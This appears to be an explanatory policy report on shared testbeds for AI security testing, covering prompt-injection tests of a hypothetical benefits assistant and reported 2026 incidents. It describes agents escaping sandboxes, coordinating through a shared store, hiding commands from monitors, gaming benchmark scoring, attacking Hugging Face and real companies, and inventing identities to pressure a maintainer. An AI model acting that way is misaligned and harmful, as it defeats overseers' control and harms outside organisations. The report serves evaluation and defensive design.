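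A short public entry would be enough for many buyers. The entry for the model inside the benefits assistant might give the version and hosting company, state that testers sent 300 unseen letters with the safeguards on, and report two results. The model never leaked another claimant's data, so the true leak rate for letters of that kind is probably below 1%. It failed on changes to bank details. The agency could then refuse to let the assistant edit bank details, and would not need to read any of the 300 letters to make that decision.

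## How would a shared testbed work, step by step?

Three American designs suggest what a shared testbed could look like: a 2022 memo, a bill that Congress has not passed, and a NIST programme that opened in July 2026. None of them would give the benefits assistant a complete security test, but together with two existing benchmarks they supply many of the parts.

### A memo and a bill

In a 2022 memo for the Institute for Progress, Tina Huang proposed a testbed at NIST for AI that agencies buy and use to serve the public. Each system would arrive with a packet describing its purpose, its designer, its data and where that data came from, the people it affects, and any proxies it uses for success. A proxy is a stand-in for the real goal, such as the number of closed cases when the aim is to pay people correctly. A team including engineers, lawyers and economists would then work out how to test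 that particular system.

Huang rejected uniform metrics, giving the example of software that detected collapsed lungs accurately at one clinical site but less accurately at another, where the patients were different. In a final report card, the team would explain its choices, present the results, describe how the system could malfunction, and give advice on monitoring it. The report card would fit the agency's own system but would be hard to compare with another agency's.

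The TEST AI Act starts from measurement standards instead. The original version, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2023), would have directed NIST and the Department of Energy to set up testbeds for misuse, malfunctions and attacks. One testbed could be classified if necessary, particularly for work on weapons of mass destruction. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024), but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

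Senators reintroduced it in May 2025 as S. 1633, with a more modest aim. NIST and the Department of Energy would run a pilot to find out whether testbeds are a good way to develop measurement standards for the AI that federal agencies use. The U.S. Senate's text sets this timetable:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The Commerce and Energy departments agree how NIST will use Energy's staff and facilities | 180 days after the bill becomes law |
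| Commerce sets up a working group of up to ten people from government, companies and universities | 90 days after that agreement |
| The group writes a public strategy, naming the standards needed and the systems to start with | One year after the group begins |
| NIST develops testbeds that follow the strategy | Two years after the bill becomes law |
| NIST reports to Congress | 180 days after the first demonstration |

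If everyone took the full time allowed, the strategy would be ready on day 635 and the testbeds would be due on day 730. That leaves about three months to build them, which is very little for anything that has to imitate an agency's systems. The strategy must cover security, including a system's tendency to leak data, but the bill does not mention hijacking or require any agency to use the testbeds.

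S. 1633 was still in committee in July 2026, according to Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 1633*. A separate bill would create testbeds with the national laboratories, but mainly to speed up breakthroughs in AI, quantum computing and robotics, as Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reported.

### A testbed that is already running

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which scores developers' models on secret datasets from other organisations, does not depend on either bill. The organisations that provide the data learn how well leading models perform on their kind of work without running a test themselves. The developers learn how their models compare with others.

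NIST protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive but not secret material, according to the questions and answers on NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. In an earlier plan for testing video software, NIST (2019) told developers to submit working systems, which its staff would run on sequestered data and NIST hardware.

AITE opened with three image-analysis tests and results from one open-source model, which NIST calls Example Model 1. Every score has a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance. On the genome test, which has 10,000 questions, the model's average error rate was 0.56 (interval 0.55 to 0.57), according to NIST's *AITE Test Results*. This is the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. A model that answered "yes" at random with probability *q* would have a false-alarm rate of *q* and a miss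 rate of 1 − *q*, which average 0.5, so Example Model 1 did slightly worse than guessing.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) sets out four phases. In the first, NIST will accept very few extra tests and models while it practises working with outsiders. It will widen the range of tasks in the second phase, take on large numbers in the third, and keep growing in the fourth. NIST eventually aims to run a fully automated service with hundreds of tests. The plan gives no dates because timing depends on capacity and on how many organisations take part.

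AITE measures performance, not resistance to attack. The benefits agency could supply a thousand invented letters and learn which model reads a change of address most accurately, but not whether a fraudster could take over that model. Even if the agency included trap letters in the dataset, NIST would run the model without the agency's case system or permissions, and nobody would rewrite the letters that failed to take it over.

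### Two parts to borrow

An assistant sometimes makes harmful mistakes without any attacker, so testers need to separate those from the effect of an attack. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, does this in its jailbreak benchmark, which Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) describe in *AILuminate Security*. Testers send the model 1,200 hazardous prompts and record the share of safe answers. They then disguise the same prompts, for example as role play, and score the new answers with the same grader. MLCommons calls the fall in the share of safe answers the Resilience Gap, and reports in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* that it averaged 19.8 percentage points across 39 text models.

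A grader's mistakes can distort the comparison between two runs even when both use the same grader. The grader here is a language model that passed 17.1% of harmful answers and failed 29.7% of harmless ones. If the true share of harmful answers is *v*, the measured share will be 0.829*v* + 0.297(1 − *v*), which simplifies to 0.297 + 0.532*v*. Subtracting one run's result from the other's removes the 0.297 but leaves the true gap multiplied by 0.532, so a gap of 20 percentage points would be measured as about 11. This assumes that the grader has the same error rates in both runs, which Goel and colleagues did not establish. They consider its accuracy too low for a finished benchmark. They had planned to release a full version in early 2026, but MLCommons still listed the benchmark as a draft in June.

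Another useful part is the "threat snapshot", which freezes an agent at one moment. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI security company Lakera and UK AISI, introduced the idea. A snapshot contains everything the model would read at that moment, the place where an attacker can insert text, and a rule for scoring what the model does next. For the benefits assistant, the moment could be after the scanner passes on a letter and before the assistant chooses an action. Testers could try hundreds of letters on several models without running the rest of the system.

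The b3 benchmark uses ten invented agents, each with three levels of defence. Its developers collected attacks through an online game, in which players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. They tried the successful attacks again on all seven models in the game and kept the seven strongest for each agent and level, 210 in total. They then ran each of these five times against 34 models. Models that reasoned before answering were generally more secure, but larger models had no consistent advantage over smaller ones, so an agency can't assume that paying for a larger model will make its system more secure.

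The public version of b3 leaves out the strongest attacks. The public attacks scored 0.18 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.56 for the 210 attacks in the full benchmark. An agency that tested only with the public set could greatly overestimate its system's security. Testers also cannot use snapshots to measure how likely a malicious document is to reach the model, so they would miss a scanner that fails to detect pale grey text. They need a copy of the whole system to find that kind of fault.

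### Preparing the benefits assistant

Suppose the benefits agency sends its assistant to a shared testbed. Every number in this worked example is invented.

At intake, the agency fills in a version of Huang's packet with extra questions about security. It lists the exact model version and hosting company, the assistant's standing instructions, its tools and permissions, its filters, and the changes that a clerk must approve. Testbed staff notice that the assistant can edit bank details without approval and assign it to the class "assistants that read letters and can change records", which determines the standard attacks and scoring rules.

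The agency and the testers then agree on a threat model that covers a fraudster who can post letters but has no login, a dishonest caseworker, and an assistant under pressure to meet an impossible deadline. They define each harm precisely. For example, a hijack counts when the bank details change on any file, whatever the assistant wrote in its reply. The agency also decides that it could tolerate successful hijacks from at most 1% of trap letters. It sets this limit before seeing any results, because a manager with a backlog might find a reason to accept 7% afterwards.

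Technicians build a copy of the system with the same model, scanner settings and permissions, but no connection to real payments or live networks. They fill it with records for 2,000 invented claimants, so that a successful attack cannot expose a real person's data. The claimants have ordinary names and untidy histories, to make the model less likely to detect the test.

The technicians check that the copy behaves like the agency's own trial installation by putting 50 harmless letters through both and comparing the logs. Two letters give different results because the copy's scanner is dropping faint text. If the technicians had missed this, the assistant would have passed every test that used pale grey instructions, but only because it never received them.

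Testers next establish a baseline by having the assistant process 200 ordinary letters five times each. It handles 95% of the runs correctly. In two runs, each involving a different letter, it puts the wrong bank details on a file. The baseline helps testers distinguish the effects of attacks from ordinary mistakes, as MLCommons does. It also identifies assistants that appear secure only because they refuse to process any letters, which would make them useless to the agency.

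### Attacking it

The testers add hidden instructions from the testbed's secret set to the same 200 letters and again run each letter five times. The bank details change in 60 of the 1,000 runs, but all 60 come from 14 letters, most of which work nearly every time. The runs are therefore not independent, so the testers count letters instead and report that 7% succeeded, with an interval from 4% to 11%.

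Two testers then spend ten days each writing attacks for this assistant. They can read its standing instructions, and find that it gives priority to notes from colleagues. They disguise their hidden text as an internal memo, and after six hours they have a letter that works. They develop the attack on one group of letters, then try the final version on 40 others they had set aside, and it succeeds with 18. A real fraudster would not normally have the instructions, so this may overstate the immediate danger, but a former contractor could supply them.

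The other two threats need separate tests. A tester posing as a caseworker makes 30 improper requests, such as asking for a list of elderly claimants who live alone, and the assistant fulfils 12. In 20 runs with an impossible deadline and no attacker, the assistant closes cases on invented grounds three times.

These results don't measure the testers' skill, so colleagues who take no part in the attacks test it by planting ten flaws in a second copy of the system. One is a filter that skips attachments, another is a log that omits changes to bank details, and a third is a model that obeys a secret phrase. Using a second copy keeps these flaws from distorting the attack results. The testers know that somebody has planted flaws, but not how many or where.

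The testers find seven of the ten planted flaws, along with 14 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 real flaws, and the testers have missed about six. The estimate is rough because only ten flaws were planted. The testers' true success rate could plausibly be from 40% to 89%, which would put the total number of real flaws between 16 and 35. The true total may well be higher, because people can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of.

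### Scoring, reporting and testing again

A program compares the case files before and after each run, so nobody has to judge whether the bank details changed. Leaks are harder to score, since the assistant might reveal a fact in different words. A language model marks the assistant's answers for leaks, and two clerks check a sample of its marks. The testers report each harm separately.

| Test | Harmful results | Rate, with 95% interval |
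|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | Bank details wrong for 2 of 200 letters | 1% (0.3–4%) |
| Standard trap letters | Bank details changed by 14 of 200 | 7% (4–11%) |
| Adapted trap letters | Bank details changed by 18 of 40 | 45% (31–60%) |
| Improper requests from a caseworker | 12 of 30 fulfilled | 40% (25–58%) |
| Impossible deadline | Cases falsely closed in 3 of 20 runs | 15% (5–36%) |

The report follows the headings of Huang's card. It also includes the kind of records Goel and colleagues recommend for auditors: the settings, the grader's version, and logs with digital fingerprints that reveal tampering.

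The agency follows the main recommendation and removes the assistant's permission to edit bank details. But the assistant still has to update postal addresses, and a fraudster who controls a claimant's address could intercept their letters. The testers rewrite the 200 standard traps to target addresses, and 16 of them work.

They give the supplier eight of these letters and keep the other eight. The supplier returns with a new filter that stops all eight letters the supplier was given, but only three of the eight it wasn't. This suggests that the supplier has mostly blocked the specific examples and left the underlying weakness in place.

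The agency eventually approves the assistant for address changes, with a clerk checking each one, and the report lists what would trigger another test. Goel and colleagues recommend testing again after a model update, a change in how people use the system, or a new class of attack. For this assistant, the testbed adds to these triggers any new permissions, new sources of text such as email, and any real incident. It also sets an expiry date of one year, in case a change goes unnoticed.

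### What to fix and what to vary

In the worked example, Huang's case-by-case tests are compatible with the TEST AI Act's measurement standards, because a procedure can be the same for every system even if much of its content differs.

| Layer | Same for every assistant of this kind | Specific to each system |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The questions | The answers |
| Threat model | The kinds of threat, and setting limits before the test | The harms and the tolerable rates |
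| Copy of the system | Invented records, and a check against the original | Tools, permissions and scanner |
| Standard attacks | The hidden instructions and the number of runs | Names and details that make each letter fit |
| Adapted attacks | The testers' time and access, and the use of unseen letters | The attacks themselves |
| Scoring | The definition of each common harm, and the intervals | Extra harms |
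| Report | The headings and records | The recommendations |

Huang's lung software example supports varying the content of tests more than varying the procedure, because a standard rule that every hospital must test the software on its own patients would have caught the problem.

Agencies can most directly compare the 7% from the standard attacks. If a tax authority's assistant scores 3% on the same instructions with the same number of runs, it probably resists them better, although the two intervals would overlap a little. The 45% from the adapted attacks is harder to compare because the tax authority's testers will have written different letters. It might be better to compare how long equally skilled testers with the same access took to find an attack that worked. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ranks models in a similar way. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026)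 describes how the organisation tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably.

This solution depends on grouping systems into sensible classes. A model that scores tax returns for signs of fraud reads numbers rather than text, so testers would learn little by attacking it with hidden instructions. It belongs in another class, with its own attacks. But if every system had its own class, testers would be back to testing case by case. The TEST AI Act's working group would have to name the applications the standards should cover first, and assistants that read documents are a good candidate because many agencies could test theirs with the same attacks.

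### Cost, updates and ageing attacks

No public estimate exists for the cost of a testbed like this. The Congressional Budget Office did not estimate what the earlier TEST AI Act would have required in annual appropriations. Continuing with invented figures, the test of the benefits assistant might take 48 working days of staff time:

- 4 for intake and the threat model
- 12 for the copy
- 3 for the baseline and standard attacks
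- 20 for the adapted attacks
- 4 for the planted flaws
- 5 for scoring and the report

A second agency with the same product might need only 25 days, because the testers could reuse part of the copy and start from attacks that had already worked. Ten agencies would then need 273 days through a shared testbed, compared with 480 if each did the whole test alone. That saves 207 days, roughly one employee's working year. A testbed with a permanent staff of ten would have to serve many more agencies to save more staff time than it used. Better tests are therefore at least as strong a reason to build one, since most agencies could not write the adapted attacks themselves.

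Model updates are a bigger problem than cost. If the full test takes six weeks and the supplier changes the model every two months, the report will be out of date soon after it arrives. The testers can rerun the baseline and standard attacks much faster. At 30 seconds a run, with ten copies working at once, all 2,000 runs would take less than two hours. If its contract allowed, the agency could keep the old model in service until the results came back. It could then ask for new adapted attacks only if the results got worse or the model had changed substantially.

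Such a quick check has limited statistical power. A rise from 14 to 22 successful letters could still be due to chance, so the testers should also look at which letters had started to work. Waiting in a queue could cancel out the time saved. NIST tests AITE models first come, first served, which is fair for researchers, but a security testbed would need to let an urgent retest of a payment system already in use go ahead of a new product that nobody uses yet.

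Attack sets also become outdated, because suppliers fix the weaknesses that testers report and fraudsters invent new tricks. After a year, an assistant might resist all 200 standard letters and still be easy to fool. The testbed could replace 50 letters every three months, partly with adapted attacks from its recent tests, so that each agency's test would help to protect the others.

Replacing letters at random could gradually change what the set covers. MLCommons (2026) complained that organisations were testing against different, unstated sets of attacks and could not easily justify their coverage to auditors. It responded by agreeing on a classification of attacks before building the benchmark. The testbed could likewise sort its letters into families, such as fake internal memos or instructions in another language, and replace each retired letter with a new one from the same family. It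 would still have to add new families as fraudsters invented them.

New letters may also be harder than old ones. Testers can measure the difference by running both sets on a few reference assistants that do not change. If those assistants fall for 7% of the old letters and 12% of the new ones, a similar rise at the benefits agency does not mean its assistant has become less secure.

MLCommons grades models against a reference system. A model rates "Good" if its share of unsafe answers is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of the reference. This makes it easier to compare models, but the grade depends heavily on the choice of reference. If the reference system gave unsafe answers 20% of the time, a model that did so 25% of the time would still be "Good". The benefits agency's limit has to stay at 1%, however badly other assistants perform.

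## How can a testbed be kept from causing harm itself?

A testbed for dangerous abilities is itself dangerous because its staff work with attack programs and with models whose safeguards the developers have removed. They also hold secret test questions and records of unfixed weaknesses. For the benefits assistant, these records would include the fake internal memo that hijacked it. A thief who copied the memo could try it on every agency that uses the same product.

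Harm can also start inside the testbed. In 2026, AI agents acted against real outside organisations during hacking tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI. None of these tests took place in a shared government testbed, but such a testbed would run similar tests on similar models.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact the other agents. Agents could install software from an internal store that was connected to every sandbox and to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents left one another notes in the store and exploited flaws in it to get online.

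Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked so that they could cheat. Many agents had tasks they could not solve. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198.

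OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and getting online. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after heavy use had crashed the store, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the store, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were online again the next day, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

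Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day, 55 days after agents first used the store to get online.

OpenAI has since stopped using ExploitGym, locked away the model that was mainly responsible, and begun putting two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk tests. It has also extended its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning. OpenAI expects staff to pause a test if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This would have helped only if someone had acted on the alert, and the staff on call in June did not act on theirs.

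The account of these missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, took no payment and saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they studied how the agents behaved, mostly from 7 to 13 July, and the company's response was outside their remit.

### Tests that Anthropic thought were offline

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the search found in tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities. The instructions told Anthropic's model, Claude, that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

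In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a version called Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after concluding that its target was real.

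Anthropic began its search on 23 July, covered 141,006 runs and found all three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The first search missed some records. In August, while gathering files for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had occurred in January. It then screened roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

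Anthropic had previously reviewed only a sample of most test transcripts, after the tests had ended. The three incidents in the first search involved six runs. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six, and one who read 10% would have missed all six more than half the time.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. By September Anthropic (2026) had instead concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. Testers therefore cannot rely on a model to notice a fault in a testbed's isolation and stop.

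Anthropic paused external hacking tests of its unreleased models and resumed them under the rules in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, a test must have no internet access, and evaluators must check this before each evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution. Instructions should forbid internet access rather than say there is none, because a model that believes this may mistake real systems for simulated ones.

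### A British test with the internet switched on

UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access because it wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do, and the agents needed to download tools. The agents ran on virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems, and none tried to break through that barrier, but no similar barrier protected the public.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test that compared two cyber ranges by running seven models on them a total of 122 times. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of the 10 runs used Mythos 5, which took such actions in about one in five of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code, but the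 maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that several attempts had come close to succeeding.

The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The team caught the activity through general security monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

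In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. That was only part of the cause, since agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. UK AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it was too slow to revisit that decision. Its testers must now justify internet access each time. The institute is also adding live monitoring, tighter network controls and checks that each task is solvable.

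### What a safe testbed needs

These cases suggest that a testbed should have no live route to outside networks, including indirect routes through shared services. Staff can copy the software a test needs into the sealed environment beforehand. Each run should get its own copy, which staff erase afterwards, because agents that can write to the same store can use it to communicate. In UK AISI's test, agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left on a public website. Invented companies should have web addresses that no real organisation can register.

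Someone who did not build the test environment should check its isolation before every test. Anthropic and Irregular both believed the internet connection was closed, and a simple attempt to reach an outside website from the test machine could have shown that it was open. A more thorough check would look for indirect routes, since agents at OpenAI got online from machines with no direct connection.

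People outside the test team should monitor the tests and have the power to stop them. Hacking tests involve activity that would be alarming elsewhere, so testers can easily mistake an escape for normal progress. In June OpenAI's responders traced the suspicious activity to a hacking test, which may have made it seem less urgent.

The monitors need a source of evidence that the model cannot alter. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts examined, although only on a small scale. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed Mythos 5's attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated. A separate record of network traffic would still have shown the connection to the internet.

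Operators should decide in advance what stops a test and who can restart it. For example, any unexpected outside connection could halt every run until an independent security officer has found the cause. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, so a rule that stopped a run within 30 minutes of its first outside connection would probably have prevented much of the damage. Restarting needs its own rule because staff can resume testing too soon. In July, OpenAI's staff fixed the flaws they had found and resumed testing before they understood how the agents had been communicating.

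Testbed operators should also have a duty to notify anyone a test may have harmed. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic took three days after finding its first incidents. Contracts with developers and agencies could set a deadline of, say, 24 hours for warning victims, even if the test is classified. METR wants independent investigations of an incident's root causes and of whether the planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Victims should not have to wait that long, because they may need to change stolen passwords the same day.

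### Who can get in

Besides containing the models they test, testers must keep out thieves and spies. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) focuses mainly on this second task. The study, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, draws on three online workshops in late 2025 and contributions from 39 experts. Google supported the project. The study covers outside evaluators' access to closed models and excludes government regulators, so its findings apply to a government testbed only by analogy.

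The researchers found no shared international standard for giving evaluators access. Developers decide case by case, security expectations are inconsistent, and the terms for levels of access vary. As a result, developers who fear theft may restrict access and leave evaluators without the information they need.

The study rates how much each kind of access increases risks such as model theft, tampering, accidental exposure and stolen login details. Permission to change a model's internal workings is the most dangerous. Evaluation results are among the least dangerous overall, but the researchers rate the risk of accidentally exposing them as high. These ratings are expert judgements, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the threats are still hypothetical.

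Hurel and colleagues recommend common terms for levels of access, shared security practices, and regular revision using evidence from real incidents. Evaluators would request only the access they need, their logins would expire automatically, and contracts would require them to report breaches. The study appeared in May 2026, two months before the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures. It deliberately focused on human actions rather than misbehaving models, so a testbed that adopted all its recommendations could still let an agent reach the internet.

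Limiting access also has a drawback. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims that a model will stay under control. A testbed may therefore need the riskiest kinds of access for some of its most important work, and would need safeguards that match the risk.

### Is one shared facility safer than many?

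A shared facility could afford permanent security staff, separate networks and round-the-clock monitoring, which few agencies could justify for an occasional test. But it would put many models, and records of their weaknesses, in one place. If ten agencies each kept their own test records and each had a 5% chance of a break-in every year, thieves would get one agency's records every two years on average. A shared facility with a 1% annual chance of a break-in would cut the average loss to a fifth of that, but a single break-in could expose all ten agencies' records.

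That 1% may be optimistic, because a more valuable target attracts more capable attackers. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes security at leading AI companies as roughly adequate against criminal gangs and insiders but not against hostile states. It also cites a reported breach in April 2026, when unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. A government testbed holding several companies' unreleased models would be at least as attractive to a foreign intelligence service.

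Staff can limit what an attacker could gain from one break-in. They could delete each model after its test, encrypt each agency's results with a different key, and store successful attacks separately from the names of the systems they defeated. Staff could also avoid gathering the models in one place by testing them remotely on the developers' own servers, but this risks exposing the secret test questions.

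A design fault in a shared testbed, such as an open connection, could also affect every agency that uses it. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments built by the same contractor. The risk of a shared fault is another reason for someone outside the testbed to check its isolation.

Better isolation can make a test less realistic. A real attacker can look things up and download tools, so a sealed hacking test may understate what a model can do. Isolation would affect tests of the benefits assistant little, since it needs only letters and a copy of the case system. For hacking tests, staff could supply saved copies of useful websites and software, but they would miss some that an attacker would use. The test report should therefore state that the model worked offline.

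If a test needs the live internet, Anthropic wants evaluators to first work out with the company whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its permitted scope. If they can't, they should keep the test sealed off from the internet and accept a less realistic score.

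## What would shared tests change in cybersecurity?

A shared testbed could start with hacking, because UK AISI already runs models through a series of cyber ranges and publishes the results. Other governments can use those results well only if they know how the institute built each range, where the attacker started and whether anyone was defending.

### How a range produces a measurement

Testers first build the network of an invented organisation, with computers, accounts, files and security controls. They choose a starting point for the attacker, perhaps outside the organisation's website or on a machine already inside the network, and a goal, such as copying a protected database. They give the model, which plays the attacker, this goal and some hacking tools, and it works alone until it succeeds or uses up its budget. The testers count the runs that reach the goal and record how far the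 others got.

The Last Ones, the range that the British and American bodies used for Kimi K3, has 32 steps, most of which must be done in order. According to TechInformed, they start with reconnaissance and attacks on websites, continue with stolen passwords and movement from machine to machine, and end with the removal of data. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that stops at step 16 has done less than half the work.

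A "capture the flag" puzzle tests one hacking skill at a time. The model exploits a weakness to retrieve hidden text, and the next puzzle starts afresh. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which combines several kinds of security test, uses cyber ranges to test whether an agent can link such skills into a long attack. If a model completes each of 32 steps 95% of the time and cannot retry, it will finish about 19% of its runs (0.95^32). At 99% per step, it will finish about 72%. Real agents can retry, so they usually do better, but a small gain in per-step reliability can still turn a model that rarely finishes into one that usually does.

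Testers can also work out the cost of each success, which has to include the cost of failed runs. If a run costs $80 and one in four succeeds, an attacker pays $320 on average for each success. A model that costs $168 a run and always succeeds costs less per success.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, each with up to 100 million tokens, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

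A month later, a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Two equally capable models could easily differ by three successes over ten runs each. The better evidence of progress was that the new version also completed Cooling Tower, an industrial range its predecessor had failed to complete.

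UK AISI then built Zero Energy, a range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute wanted to test whether a model could find its own way through a network designed to be secure, with no route planted for it (UK AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The work took five months, and UK AISI expected the range to stay difficult for some time. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run.

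| Results published | Model | Range | Runs completed | Further detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps on average |
| May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | Might have succeeded with a bigger budget or other prompts |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | Median success took 42.6 hours and $429 |
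| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Median success took 15.4 hours and $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault in the test computers. The often-quoted figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run.

The testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards and ran the test without internet access. The Zero Energy network had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Both Astra models treated the network as a research problem, testing hypotheses and building their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this in its ranges before.

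Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74% on this network. They provide much less evidence about other networks, because all twelve runs used the same one. A shared testbed would therefore need several networks at each level of difficulty.

### What the set-up error changes

A misconfiguration in Zero Energy gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than UK AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but Thesis9 reports that UK AISI treats the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", as though an intruder already had some access.

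The chance of a successful attack from outside is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of taking over the network once inside. Zero Energy measured something close to the latter. A model that got into such a network 20% of the time and then always took it over would have an overall success rate of 20%. Nobody has measured the chance of getting in, so the result does not show that either model could break into a hardened company from the internet.

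It remains strong evidence about what happens after a break-in. Many real attackers get in by other means, such as buying a stolen password or persuading an employee to open an attachment, and could then use a model to carry out the rest of the attack.

Comparisons between the three models are also still fairly reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same head start and still failed, so the error did not make the range trivial. The error doesn't invalidate the contrast with April either, because UK AISI had also given Mythos Preview access to the network it attacked.

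The error will do more damage to future comparisons. In the next version, UK AISI plans to test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it. If a new model succeeds in half of its runs from outside, testers will not be able to tell whether it is weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra until they run GPT-6.2 Astra from outside too.

An expert review of the range's design did not catch the mistake, as such a review can miss faults in how technicians set up the range. If a second government had run the same range from the same written instructions, its staff might have noticed that the starting access did not match.

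### One scale for several decisions

Each organisation that has to judge a model's hacking ability currently uses its own standard. The NSA's threshold under Executive Order 14409 is classified, so outsiders can't tell how a model that meets it would perform on Zero Energy. OpenAI publishes its definition of a "Critical" model. A model qualifies if it can, without human help, develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

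UK AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models, particularly on the second criterion. Results on the range separated the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level lower, at "High". But the second criterion requires an attack from start to finish, and the set-up error meant that part of the start was already done.

The word "hardened" also makes results difficult to compare. Irregular, which builds hacking tests for AI developers, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". UK AISI describes the same model taking over a hardened network in every completed run. Both can be right, because the two organisations tested different targets and have no common definition of the word. With a shared range, they could instead report a result that others could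 check, such as "takes over Zero Energy from outside in at least half its runs, for under $500 a run".

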